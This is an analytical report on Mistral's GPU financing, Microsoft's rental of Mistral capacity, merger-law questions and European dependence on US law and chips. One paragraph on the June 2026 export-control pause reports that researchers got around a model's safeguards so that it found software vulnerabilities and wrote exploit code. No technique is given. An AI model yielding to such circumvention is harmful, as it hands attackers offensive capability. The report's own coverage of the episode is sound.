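Even €20 million per megawatt looks too low for Vera Rubin. At 2.5 to 4.3 kW per GPU, the racks alone would cost about $28 million to $49 million per megawatt, or €24 million to €42 million. These figures use the maximum reported price, so Mistral may pay less, but they exclude the building and the electricity.

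At Mensch's 2 kW per GPU, the March loan comes to about $30 million per megawatt in debt alone, because the 13,800 GPUs that the $830 million helped to buy would need about 28 MW. Dividing the loan by the 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel gives $19 million per megawatt, which seems to support the lower figure, but the 44 MW is the site's total and probably includes GPUs that Mistral already had.

Mensch estimates that 1 GW costs $50 billion over five years. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, or about $156,000 over five years. A gigawatt can power between 233,000 and 400,000 of these GPUs, so the total is $36 billion to $63 billion, with Mensch's figure near the middle.

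The table converts these estimates to euros at September's rate of about $1.16.

| Basis | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's €4 billion programme, if it covers 200 MW | €4 billion | €20 billion |
| Vera Rubin racks only, at the maximum price | €5–8 billion | €24–42 billion |
| Owning and running the GPUs for five years, from SemiAnalysis's hourly cost | €6–11 billion | €31–54 billion |
| Mensch's estimate over five years | €8.6 billion | €43 billion |

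The €4 billion could still be a sensible budget for Mistral's up-front spending alone. Mistral's landlords pay for most of the buildings, and it pays for electricity only once the GPUs are running. Mistral also already has 44 MW. Racks for the remaining 156 MW would cost €3.8 billion to €6.6 billion, so €4 billion might just cover them. The figure of €20 million per megawatt is best treated as a minimum for what Mistral must spend up front, not as the full cost.

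### Is there enough money?

For the 156 MW, the answer depends mostly on how much of the capacity customers agree to pay for in advance.

In the previous section's invented loan example, the borrower had to pay for 18% of the hardware itself if a customer had signed for all of it, and 47% if nobody had. Suppose Mistral puts €1.5 billion, half of its September money, into new GPUs. That would support about €8.3 billion of hardware if customers had signed for all of it, which is more than the 156 MW needs, but only €3.2 billion without contracts, which is less than it needs.

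Microsoft's commitment and the ECUs could determine whether Mistral reaches 200 MW. The European Investment Bank is considering lending about €1 billion, which would provide part of the borrowing. But Mistral will keep tens of megawatts for its own models, and lenders may be less willing to finance that capacity, so Mistral might have to pay for a larger share of that hardware itself.

The next 800 MW is much harder to pay for. The racks alone would cost €19 billion to €34 billion at today's prices. If Mistral had contracts for all of the capacity, it would need €3.5 billion to €6 billion of its own money, which would take one or two more share sales like September's. If it had no contracts, it would need €9 billion to €16 billion, and even the low end of that range is more than 40% of investors' valuation of the company.

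Mistral would also have to find customers. At $4.92 per GPU-hour, the minimum rent that SemiAnalysis calculated for a five-year contract, 800 MW of Rubin GPUs would need to earn $8 billion to $14 billion a year. Mistral hopes to be earning a little under $1 billion a year by the end of 2026, and even a $10 billion contract with Microsoft would add only $2 billion a year for five years. Mistral would need several more customers as large as Microsoft, very fast growth in its own AI business, or both.

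These figures assume 2026 hardware, and Mistral will buy newer chips for much of this capacity. It doesn't have to raise all the money at once. Its target is "up to" 1 GW, and it can add a building when it has customers for one. If the money runs short, Mistral will most likely get less capacity or get it later.

### Investors who are also customers

Several companies have more than one reason to want Mistral to grow. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral, sells it GPUs and is apparently renting some of them back. ASML is a shareholder and an ECU customer. Microsoft was an investor before it became a customer. The bank BNP Paribas is a shareholder, a customer and one of the lenders behind the March loan.

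Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Suppose an investor buys €100 million of Mistral's shares and signs a contract for €100 million of computing. Mistral can then show other investors and lenders €100 million of demand, although the investor has in effect supplied the money to build what it is buying. If many of Mistral's contracts were like this, they could learn little from its order book about whether other companies want the capacity. Writing about ASML, The Next Web argued that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than "an order from a stranger".

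These companies may, however, be buying something they need. ASML uses Mistral's technology in engineering, and W.Media relays an example from ASML in which an AI-assisted tool was 120 times faster than existing methods at similar accuracy. CMA CGM's chief executive said that thousands of its employees were already using Mistral's AI. An investor might also sign a contract because it knows the supplier well, but it still has to pay for what it buys.

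Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral in 2024 was far too small to explain the deal. If Mistral still buys computing from Azure, some of Microsoft's money could flow back to Microsoft, but probably not much, since Azure was only a minor supplier in 2024.

ASML is harder to judge because the size of its ECU commitment is secret. It is also the only one of the five ECU customers on Mistral's list of September investors, although that list wouldn't include earlier shareholders who didn't take part. Caisse des Dépôts, a state institution, may be willing to pay for European computing partly as a matter of policy. Its chief executive said in the ECU announcement that Europe needs to innovate "without relying on foreign actors".

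The concern applies most to Nvidia, which profits when Mistral buys its GPUs, wherever the money comes from. But Nvidia has little need to create demand at the moment. It sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin hardware in one quarter and could easily sell the chips Mistral buys to someone else. If GPUs became plentiful, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to support its customers, and its purchases from them would be weaker evidence of demand.

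## Why does Microsoft rent capacity from Mistral?

Microsoft rents capacity from Mistral mainly because customers want more computing than Microsoft can supply. Microsoft told investors this in July and October 2026, and the two companies also mentioned growing demand in their press release. European politics probably helps explain why Microsoft chose Mistral. Some reporters have suggested that Microsoft avoided buying shares to escape scrutiny from competition regulators, but neither company appears to have said so.

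### How short of capacity is Microsoft?

Eight days after the Mistral announcement, Microsoft (2026) told investors in its *FY26 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference Call* that demand for Azure still exceeded capacity. Microsoft benefits if investors believe this, so its results are better evidence than the statement. Azure's revenue grew 43% in the year to the June quarter, more than Microsoft had expected. Hood, the finance chief, said this was partly because engineers had got more out of existing machines and brought new ones into use earlier. Customers quickly bought the extra capacity, which they wouldn't have done if Azure already had plenty to spare.

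Microsoft was already building fast. It added 31 data centres and about 1 GW of capacity in that quarter, and expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years. Its capital spending for the quarter was $41 billion, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 信報's *美股業績丨微軟季度Azure雲端收入增逾40% 資本開支少於預期* (2026). About two thirds of that went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the September quarter, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood again told investors that demand exceeded supply, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

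One sign that the pressure could ease is that Microsoft had $677 billion in signed but unfulfilled business contracts at the end of September, almost the same as three months earlier. New commercial orders were 12% lower than a year before, although an unusually large Azure order had inflated the earlier figure. If Microsoft signed with Mistral for five years, it could still be paying long after the shortage ends.

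These numbers are worldwide, and Microsoft doesn't publish the gap between supply and demand in Europe. But it can't always use spare GPUs in Texas for a customer in Munich. Microsoft lets European customers have their data stored and processed within the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries, and it has extended this to AI tools such as Copilot. To serve those customers, it needs GPUs in the region, which includes both France and Sweden.

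### What does renting save?

Renting mostly saves Microsoft time. To build a data centre, Microsoft would have to secure land, permits and a grid connection before it could install anything. Mistral and its landlords have already done much of this work at the three sites they have announced. Microsoft would save the most time at Bruyères-le-Châtel, which is already running. It would have to wait until 2027 for Borlänge, but a site it hadn't started would probably take longer.

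Mistral's buildings, power and perhaps its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips are more useful to Microsoft than its help with installing them. Microsoft has nearly halved the time between new GPUs arriving and entering service in its largest regions, whereas Mistral took about seven months with its first GB200 racks.

Renting also saves Microsoft upfront capital, because Mistral and its lenders pay for the hardware. This is less valuable to Microsoft than to most customers. Microsoft's operations generated $55.4 billion in cash in the June quarter, and it had $19.6 billion left after paying for property and equipment. It can almost certainly borrow more cheaply than Mistral, which will try to recover its higher financing costs through the rent. Still, Microsoft has told investors that it will keep generating more cash than it spends in the year to June 2027, and spreading payments over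 several years makes that easier.

### What does it cost?

The obvious cost of renting is Mistral's margin. At SemiAnalysis's minimum rent of $4.92 an hour, a supplier would charge $1.35 an hour more than its costs per GPU, or about $59,000 over five years. For 10,000 GPUs, that comes to roughly $590 million. Microsoft would save less than that by owning the GPUs, because part of the margin is a return on capital that it would have to put up itself.

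Microsoft may be renting these GPUs, despite what seems a high price, because it can't build its own capacity fast enough. If so, the alternative is to turn customers away, and renting makes sense as long as customers pay enough to cover the rent and the cost of Azure's software and support.

Microsoft also gives up some flexibility. Hood told investors that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, which are its largest cost and have fairly short lead times. It could delay filling a building it already owned. A take-or-pay contract with Mistral wouldn't allow that. In return, Mistral would bear the risk that the GPUs are worth little when the contract ends.

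Finally, renting gives Microsoft less **control over delivery**. Its capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the gap partly to third-party computing capacity that had slipped to the second half, presumably of the financial year (January to June 2027). This fits the drop in the forecast for calendar 2026, from about $175 billion in July to about $170 billion in October, according to 第一财经's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

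If late third-party capacity lowers Microsoft's capital spending, the company must be counting some of that capacity as capital spending, probably through finance leases. It could treat the Mistral contract the same way.

Bloomberg and CNBC have since reported that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). It isn't clear whether the review includes Mistral, but it would matter to Mistral if Microsoft became stricter with late suppliers, given the delay at Mistral's first site.

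Microsoft seems likely to keep renting capacity for now, since it already relies on third-party providers such as Nebius and IREN alongside its own and leased data centres. In *Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints, CapEx Acceleration to Continue*, Foley (2026) expected the capacity shortage to last for the foreseeable future.

### What did Microsoft promise Europe?

Microsoft announced its European Digital Commitments in April 2025, at a time of tension over trade between the United States and the EU. The Stack adds that regulators and others had been scrutinising its software licensing. There were five commitments:

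1. Help build a broad AI and cloud ecosystem in Europe.
2. Keep services running through political crises. Microsoft promised to fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary.
3. Protect the privacy of European data.
4. Help defend Europe against cyberattacks.
5. Support Europe's economic competitiveness, including open-source software.

The computing deal relates mainly to Microsoft's plan to increase its European data centre capacity by 40% in two years, or by about April 2027. Including earlier construction, capacity would more than double between 2023 and 2027, and Microsoft would have cloud operations in more than 200 data centres. The two growth targets imply that capacity had already grown by roughly 43% or more between 2023 and the announcement.

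### Does Mistral's capacity count towards the 40%?

Microsoft hasn't said whether the GPUs it rents from Mistral count towards its European capacity target. It wrote of "our European datacenter capacity", which could mean only buildings it owns or leases, or everything that Azure runs on. In the July release, Microsoft and Mistral wrote that the computing agreement expands Microsoft's "capacity footprint in Europe" and "supports" the commitments, which could be true even if none of the GPUs count towards the target.

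Microsoft probably includes at least some rented capacity when it describes its progress on the 40% plan. Its April 2026 progress report, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), lists new investments in Portugal, Norway and the UK directly after restating the plan, and Nscale is supplying Microsoft with GPUs in both Portugal and Norway. The report gives no figure for how much of the 40% Microsoft has achieved.

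Timing is a bigger problem because if most of Microsoft's GPUs go to Borlänge, they are unlikely to be in production by April 2027. They could still count towards the doubling by 2027 if Microsoft measures it at the end of that year. Blackwell GPUs at Bruyères could count towards both.

Mistral probably supplies a modest amount of capacity. The earlier estimate of 6,000 to 23,000 GPUs equals about 15 to 100 MW. Microsoft doesn't publish its European capacity in megawatts, but if it had 2 GW in April 2025, it would need another 800 MW to reach its 40% growth target, and Mistral would supply between 2% and 12% of that. Even 100 MW is a tenth of what Microsoft added worldwide in one quarter. If Microsoft only wanted to reach its European target, Nscale's much larger sites would help more.

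The deal fits better with a vaguer part of the same commitment, Microsoft's promise to collaborate with European companies "across the tech ecosystem". Its more specific promise was to let European cloud providers offer Microsoft software on their own infrastructure, on better terms than Amazon and Google get. With Mistral, Microsoft is instead using a European company's infrastructure for its own services. This goes further in one respect, because Microsoft pays the European company.

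Renting is also less permanent than owning data centres. When Microsoft made the commitments, it reassured Europeans that its data centre investments "aren't on wheels", meaning it couldn't easily remove them. But it can stop renting from Mistral when the contract ends, although the data centres would stay in Europe.

When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the July release that the company was honouring its commitments, he was talking about offering Mistral's models in Microsoft's sovereign cloud, its service for customers that want more control over their data and operations. Nadella, the chief executive, also mentioned only the models when he told investors about the partnership. The political benefit that Microsoft has advertised most therefore comes from the models, which it could have offered without renting any GPUs. According to Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious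 Tech Execs In Europe*, more data centres don't by themselves make European customers less vulnerable to geopolitical volatility.

### Did Microsoft avoid shares because of regulators?

This explanation seems to come from the press. On the day of the announcement, Stanciuc wrote that a deal without new shares "reads as a careful answer to Brussels", which is openly an interpretation. The next day, IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) called the structure "deliberate" and linked it to the risk of EU antitrust scrutiny, but didn't attribute this to either company. Smith's reported remarks to Reuters include no reason for the lack of a new stake, and the companies' release doesn't discuss shares or competition law.

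The inference is reasonable because regulators had looked at the relationship before, but there are simpler reasons for leaving out shares. A customer that needs GPUs doesn't normally have to buy part of the supplier. Mistral could also raise money from other investors, as its September share sale showed. A large American shareholder might have made it harder for Mistral to present itself as an independent European company.

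### Why the UK let the 2024 partnership through

The UK's CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral on 24 April 2024, opened a merger inquiry on 16 May and announced the next day that it had no jurisdiction (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024).

UK merger law can apply even when nobody buys a company outright. It is enough for one company to gain "material influence" over another's commercial policy, such as its strategy and how it sells its products. The CMA looked at four ways in which Microsoft might have gained it:

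- **Shares and the board.** Microsoft's bonds would have become less than 1% of Mistral, and it had no board seat, special votes or vetoes.
- **Computing.** Azure supplied only a modest part of the computing that Mistral had under contract. The agreement didn't require Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for its decisions.
- **Distribution.** Mistral could sell its models elsewhere, and already did so through Amazon and Snowflake.
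- **Research.** The companies had discussed working together in future, but the CMA thought these plans were unlikely to give Microsoft influence.

It also considered these together and reached the same conclusion. Microsoft welcomed the decision, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Under the CMA's reasoning, a company may face scrutiny even if it buys no shares. The CMA said a computing agreement could give a supplier material influence over an AI developer that became dependent on it, for instance through an exclusivity clause. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* likewise concludes that one company can influence another through a commercial contract without owning any of it. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised this test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on many ordinary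 business relationships.

### Could the 2026 deal raise the same question?

Renting capacity from Mistral could give Microsoft influence over the company, and in one way the case for this is stronger than in 2024. Microsoft's investment in Mistral bonds was small, but its rent could make up a large part of Mistral's revenue. The CMA lists customer relationships and financial dependency among the possible sources of influence. If Mistral's lenders also relied on the rent, Mistral might hesitate to upset Microsoft when setting prices or choosing which other clouds could sell its models.

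A firm contract would limit Microsoft's influence over Mistral, because Microsoft would have to keep paying even if it disliked Mistral's decisions. Its influence would be greatest near the end of the term, when Mistral wanted a renewal. Any exclusivity or consent rights would also affect Microsoft's influence, but those terms are private.

No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the 2026 deal. In the UK, the CMA normally has four months after a merger to refer it for an in-depth investigation. If the July announcement started that period, it ended around 21 November, unless the CMA extended it. The period may not have started if the CMA thinks important parts of the deal are still secret.

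EU merger rules should be even less of an obstacle to a rental contract. They generally apply only when one company gains control of another, which is harder to show than material influence. Fortune reported in 2024 that EU regulators saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI, because it fell short of a takeover.

### Which explanation fits best?

Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity is the reason best supported by evidence. It also explains why Microsoft signed similar contracts in New Jersey and Texas, where the European commitments and Mistral's reputation were irrelevant.

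Microsoft may have chosen Mistral over a specialist such as Nscale or Nebius partly because Mistral had capacity to offer and the two companies were already negotiating about models. Microsoft has also promised to support European technology and wants European governments' business, so it gets more goodwill from renting from France's best-known AI company than from an ordinary GPU supplier. That goodwill is probably a real benefit to Microsoft, though there is no direct evidence of how much it influenced the decision.

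Competition law could explain, at most, why the deal includes no shares. Microsoft could have wanted the GPUs, liked the politics and been glad to avoid another merger inquiry, all at the same time. Whether Microsoft renews the contract may be better evidence of its motives. If it has enough European capacity of its own by then and still pays Mistral's margin, politics will look like a much bigger part of the explanation.

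## Who controls the capacity, and does it make Europe less dependent on the United States?

Mistral will probably own and run the GPUs, but Microsoft, which has to obey US law wherever the GPUs are, controls the service that Azure customers use. The deal therefore does little to make an Azure customer less dependent on the United States. It could help Europe indirectly if Microsoft's money pays for capacity that Mistral couldn't otherwise build.

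### Four kinds of control

If a German manufacturer uses Azure to run an AI model on one of Mistral's GPUs, control over that work has at least four parts, held by different companies and governments.

| Kind of control | Who has it | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines stand | A European country, probably France or Sweden | The sites, and whether customers can choose one |
| Who owns and operates them | Probably Mistral, in another company's building | Who owns each machine, and who runs it day to day |
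| Whose software and accounts customers use | Microsoft | Which Mistral software, if any, runs underneath |
| Whose law applies | The US through Microsoft, plus the EU and the host country | Any protection in the contract against US orders |

Mistral leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners, as Mensch confirmed in the Assemblée nationale hearing in May. One of those partners, Digital Realty at Les Ulis, is American.

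Microsoft and Mistral did not say who will operate the machines that Microsoft uses. If Microsoft rents bare-metal servers, Mistral's technicians could replace a broken GPU but might have no way to read what runs on it. If Mistral also manages the software, its staff might have more access.

Microsoft will use the chips to serve its own customers (european.cloud, 2026), so the customer's relationship is with Microsoft either way. If Microsoft closed the manufacturer's account, the GPU near Paris would keep working, but the manufacturer couldn't reach it. The manufacturer could become a direct customer of Mistral, but it would have to move its data and rebuild anything that relied on Azure.

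BTW Media says customers would also need to know where Microsoft keeps usage records, who administers the system and which kinds of support cross borders. The companies haven't answered these questions for the Mistral capacity.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches a French data centre

The US CLOUD Act requires technology companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed it in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

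If US prosecutors wanted the German manufacturer's files, they could get a warrant and serve it on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft would then retrieve the files through Azure, without anyone having to enter the French data centre or ask Mistral. Even if Microsoft only rented the racks, it would almost certainly still control the data as long as Azure could retrieve it.

Under the Act, US prosecutors need a legal order for particular data on Azure, and Microsoft can challenge the order. EU data protection law restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement, so Microsoft could face conflicting obligations. According to Briefly, a news summary site, Microsoft has acknowledged that it can't guarantee data will never reach the US government when the law requires it.

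Encryption helps if only the customer has the keys, but a GPU normally has to work on decrypted data. Some newer hardware can also protect data during processing. The companies haven't said whether Azure customers will get this protection on Mistral's machines.

Mistral itself has argued for a strict definition of a sovereign cloud. At the May hearing, its head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, said that having a legal entity in a European country wasn't enough. She said that foreign entities must not control the provider and that the data must never come under US jurisdiction, citing the CLOUD Act as an example. An Azure service running on Mistral's GPUs meets neither requirement.

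A customer that buys directly from Mistral is in a better position because it doesn't have to go through Microsoft. But Mistral has operations in the United States, which might give US courts some authority over the company.

The best protection in the July announcement is the fully disconnected version of Azure Local. The customer's data stays on its own machines, so Microsoft normally has no copy to hand over. But this version is part of the software agreement and doesn't use Mistral's GPUs.

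### The June 2026 pause

The CLOUD Act can expose a customer's data, but it can't be used to switch off a service. The US government used export controls to do that in June 2026.

The American AI company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

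According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that this was minor, since less capable models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government didn't publish the letter, and Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the security concern.

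The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, gives the same start and end dates for the controls.

Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry, so European customers who used it there lost access. Running the model on GPUs in France wouldn't have helped them, because the order depended on who was using the model, regardless of where the hardware was.

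Dastin wrote that the pause had made technological independence a more urgent issue in Europe, which helps explain why so much coverage of the Microsoft deal was about sovereignty. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, called the pause a reminder that relying on any single provider is risky. He thinks Microsoft is reducing that risk by offering models from several companies.

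The pause probably didn't cause the deal. It began less than six weeks before the announcement, which is a short time to negotiate a contract worth billions, and the companies didn't link the two in their release.

### Did the US block OpenAI's models too?

SiliconANGLE reported that the United States had blocked its allies' access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dastin correctly mentioned only Anthropic.

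On 26 June, OpenAI launched its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only for a small group of customers cleared by the US government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the limit and that OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary. AP (2026) also reported that OpenAI had received a request, but it reported an effective ban on Anthropic's model.

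The limit affected American customers as well as foreign ones, and nobody lost access to a model they were already using. According to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), OpenAI was due to open the GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July. Microsoft and Mistral announced their deal 12 days later.

The mistake is understandable, because most European companies couldn't use the new model for those two weeks. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI complained that this kind of process kept its best tools from "global partners". "Voluntary" may also be too generous a word, since the government had just forced a rival's models offline.

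### What could export controls do to Mistral's GPUs?

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In principle, the department could send Nvidia one about GPUs for Mistral.

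A licence requirement would most seriously affect GPUs that Nvidia hasn't delivered yet. Mistral still has to build most of the capacity it has promised, so the requirement could stop its expansion even if every existing site kept running.

An export order wouldn't switch off GPUs that were already installed, but it could block replacement parts, software updates and the help Mistral sometimes needs from Nvidia's engineers. Without these, a large cluster would gradually lose machines as parts failed, and it could become less secure.

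Export controls can also restrict what happens to hardware after it leaves the United States. If they covered Mistral's GPUs, the company might need permission to move them from France to Sweden, and a bank that seized them might need permission to sell them.

Such an order against France or Sweden looks unlikely. Both are US allies, and both were exempt from the main limits on chip exports in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later chose not to enforce. Commerce would also need a legal basis. The June letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, which would be hard to apply to an ordinary French data centre.

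But Commerce applied that rule much more broadly in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was outside the rules. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court.

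If Commerce's new interpretation stands, Azure could be easier to interrupt than Mistral's hardware. The US government could order Microsoft to stop providing a particular AI service to foreign customers, and the effect would be immediate. Mistral would still have working GPUs, which it could offer to those customers directly if its contract with Microsoft allowed.

Mistral can't easily escape its dependence on American chips. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American, and European-designed alternatives barely exist, as SiliconANGLE points out. Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that it was a bit too early for Mistral to think about designing its own chip. He said that if someone else designed a great chip for running today's AI models, Mistral would probably use it, and that the company talks to young European chip companies and tries to help them.

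### The companies' case

Smith told Reuters that putting Mistral's models on Azure Local and on Mistral's own capacity would combine American and European technology in a way that "provides continuous and assured access".

The argument that Mistral makes Europe less dependent on the United States is most convincing for customers that install an open model such as Medium 3.5 on their own machines. A copy they already have is hard to take back, and an order against American models like the one in June wouldn't cover a French model. Access is less certain for customers that use Mistral's GPUs through Azure, because Microsoft must be allowed to provide the service. Microsoft has promised to fight government orders to suspend its European cloud, but a lawsuit would keep the service running only if a court quickly suspended the order. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but had to comply immediately.

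Mensch told Reuters that the companies were "closing the gap on the infrastructure side in Europe". In May, he had told the deputies that Europe couldn't compete in AI without foreign suppliers, so sovereignty should mean having bargaining power rather than being isolated. He said a region has that power only if it produces and exports some digital services instead of importing them all.

By that logic, Europe gains something when Microsoft needs a French company's GPUs. But Mistral supplies only a small part of Microsoft's capacity, so Microsoft could replace Mistral much more easily than Mistral could replace a customer paying hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The deal may give Microsoft more bargaining power over Mistral than it gives Europe over Microsoft.

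### The critics' case

In *La Machine #86*, a newsletter about French technology, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand called the deal "a striking twist in Europe's sovereignty debate" because Europe's leading independent AI company was helping an American cloud provider expand in Europe. BTW Media argued that European AI infrastructure now depends more on an American buyer and an American chip supplier, and that calling it sovereign doesn't resolve the tension.

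Patience was sceptical for a different reason. He wrote that the companies' release implies Mistral has a special place in sovereign computing, but that in practice Microsoft treats it as one option alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and its own models. His firm, Futurum, does paid work for many technology companies, including some he discusses.

Some of the best arguments against the deal come from Mensch's own testimony. He warned the deputies that American companies were buying up Europe's energy supply for AI, and that once they had it, European companies would have nothing left to run AI on. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry, asked whether regulation could stop foreign companies from filling new data centres and locking Europeans out. Mensch replied that current EU law didn't allow such regulation. Ten weeks later, Mistral announced that it would rent some of its capacity to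 Microsoft.

Mensch also argued that Europe should avoid supplying only the basic inputs while other countries earn the profits. He estimated that 1 GW costs about $10 billion a year and can earn about $20 billion from selling finished AI services. If Mistral rented out the GPUs instead, the same $10 billion of costs would bring in about $13.8 billion, based on SemiAnalysis's figures of $3.57 an hour in costs and $4.92 in rent. Mistral's profit would be $3.8 billion instead of $10 billion, and Microsoft could earn the difference. The comparison is rough because it mixes two sets of estimates, but renting to Microsoft clearly gives up some of the profit that Mensch wanted Europe to keep.

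A lot of Microsoft's money may also go back to the United States. At $4.92 an hour, renting out one GPU for five years brings in about $215,000. At the highest reported price for a Vera Rubin rack, the hardware costs about $122,000 per GPU, so more than half the rent could go to Nvidia and the other companies that make the rack.

La Clé Publique argues that relying on American chips doesn't make the project pointless. It defines sovereignty as keeping enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice. A company that imports chips and runs its own data centres has more choice than one that must also rent nearly all its computing from foreign clouds. This seems right for Mistral and its direct customers, but applies less to customers who reach Mistral's GPUs only through Azure.

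### Does Microsoft's use displace European customers?

In the short run, each GPU reserved for Microsoft is probably one fewer for Mistral's European customers. Some of Microsoft's customers on those GPUs will also be European, so the capacity may still serve Europe, but through an American provider.

Over a longer period, the answer depends on what limits Mistral's growth.

**If Mistral is short of long-term customers**, Microsoft's contract should increase Europe's total compute capacity. In the earlier loan example, Mistral funds 18% of the hardware's cost itself with a full contract and 47% without one. Buying €100 million of GPUs for Microsoft would therefore use €18 million of Mistral's own money, which would have supported only about €39 million of GPUs without contracts. Other customers would lose that €39 million of GPUs, but Europe would have €61 million more in total.

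If Mistral already has enough European contracts but is short of its own money, Microsoft would displace European customers one for one, because the €18 million could have supported €100 million of GPUs for them instead. The same is true if chips or grid connections are scarce, since a contract with Microsoft doesn't create more of either.

Mensch testified that Mistral would like to pay for more data centre space but needed more demand, which suggests that Microsoft's commitment could help fund new capacity. But he also said that the AI industry was short of chips, memory and electricity, and that customers were asking for more computing than they had planned, which suggests that Microsoft could displace other customers. Capacity is mostly fixed until about the end of 2027, so Microsoft will most likely displace some European customers until then and help pay for additional capacity after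 that.

Patience reports that Microsoft described the commitment as following the production of Vera Rubin, "rather than a fixed multi-year contract". This makes a five-year term less certain, and the financing benefit too, because lenders would probably give Mistral less credit for a looser commitment.

Mistral doesn't seem to have raised its targets because of the deal. In May, Mensch told the deputies that Mistral aimed to reach 1 GW by 2029, and in July Dastin gave the date as 2030. Microsoft's money may be helping Mistral carry out its existing plans. That would still be useful if Mistral couldn't have afforded them otherwise.

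Campus IA at Fouju is a better candidate for additional capacity. According to La Clé Publique, Mistral has secured 96 MW there, plans to grow to 200 MW, and expects it to open in early 2028. This reservation makes Fouju a much stronger candidate for Microsoft's French capacity than Mistral's small stake in the campus would suggest. But La Clé Publique doesn't link the reservation to Microsoft, and Mistral may have arranged it before the two companies signed their deal.

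Several kinds of evidence would help settle the question:

- Documents from a lender or from Mistral showing that a particular site went ahead because of Microsoft's payments.
- The contract's rules on who gets GPUs first if a site is late. If Microsoft has priority, European customers bear more of the risk.
- Waiting times and prices for Mistral's European customers. Long waits while Microsoft's GPUs sat idle would be strong evidence of displacement.
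- The amount of capacity left for other customers at the end of 2027, compared with what Mistral could have financed alone. If Mistral has 200 MW and Microsoft uses 50 MW, other users are better off only if Mistral would have built less than 150 MW without the deal.
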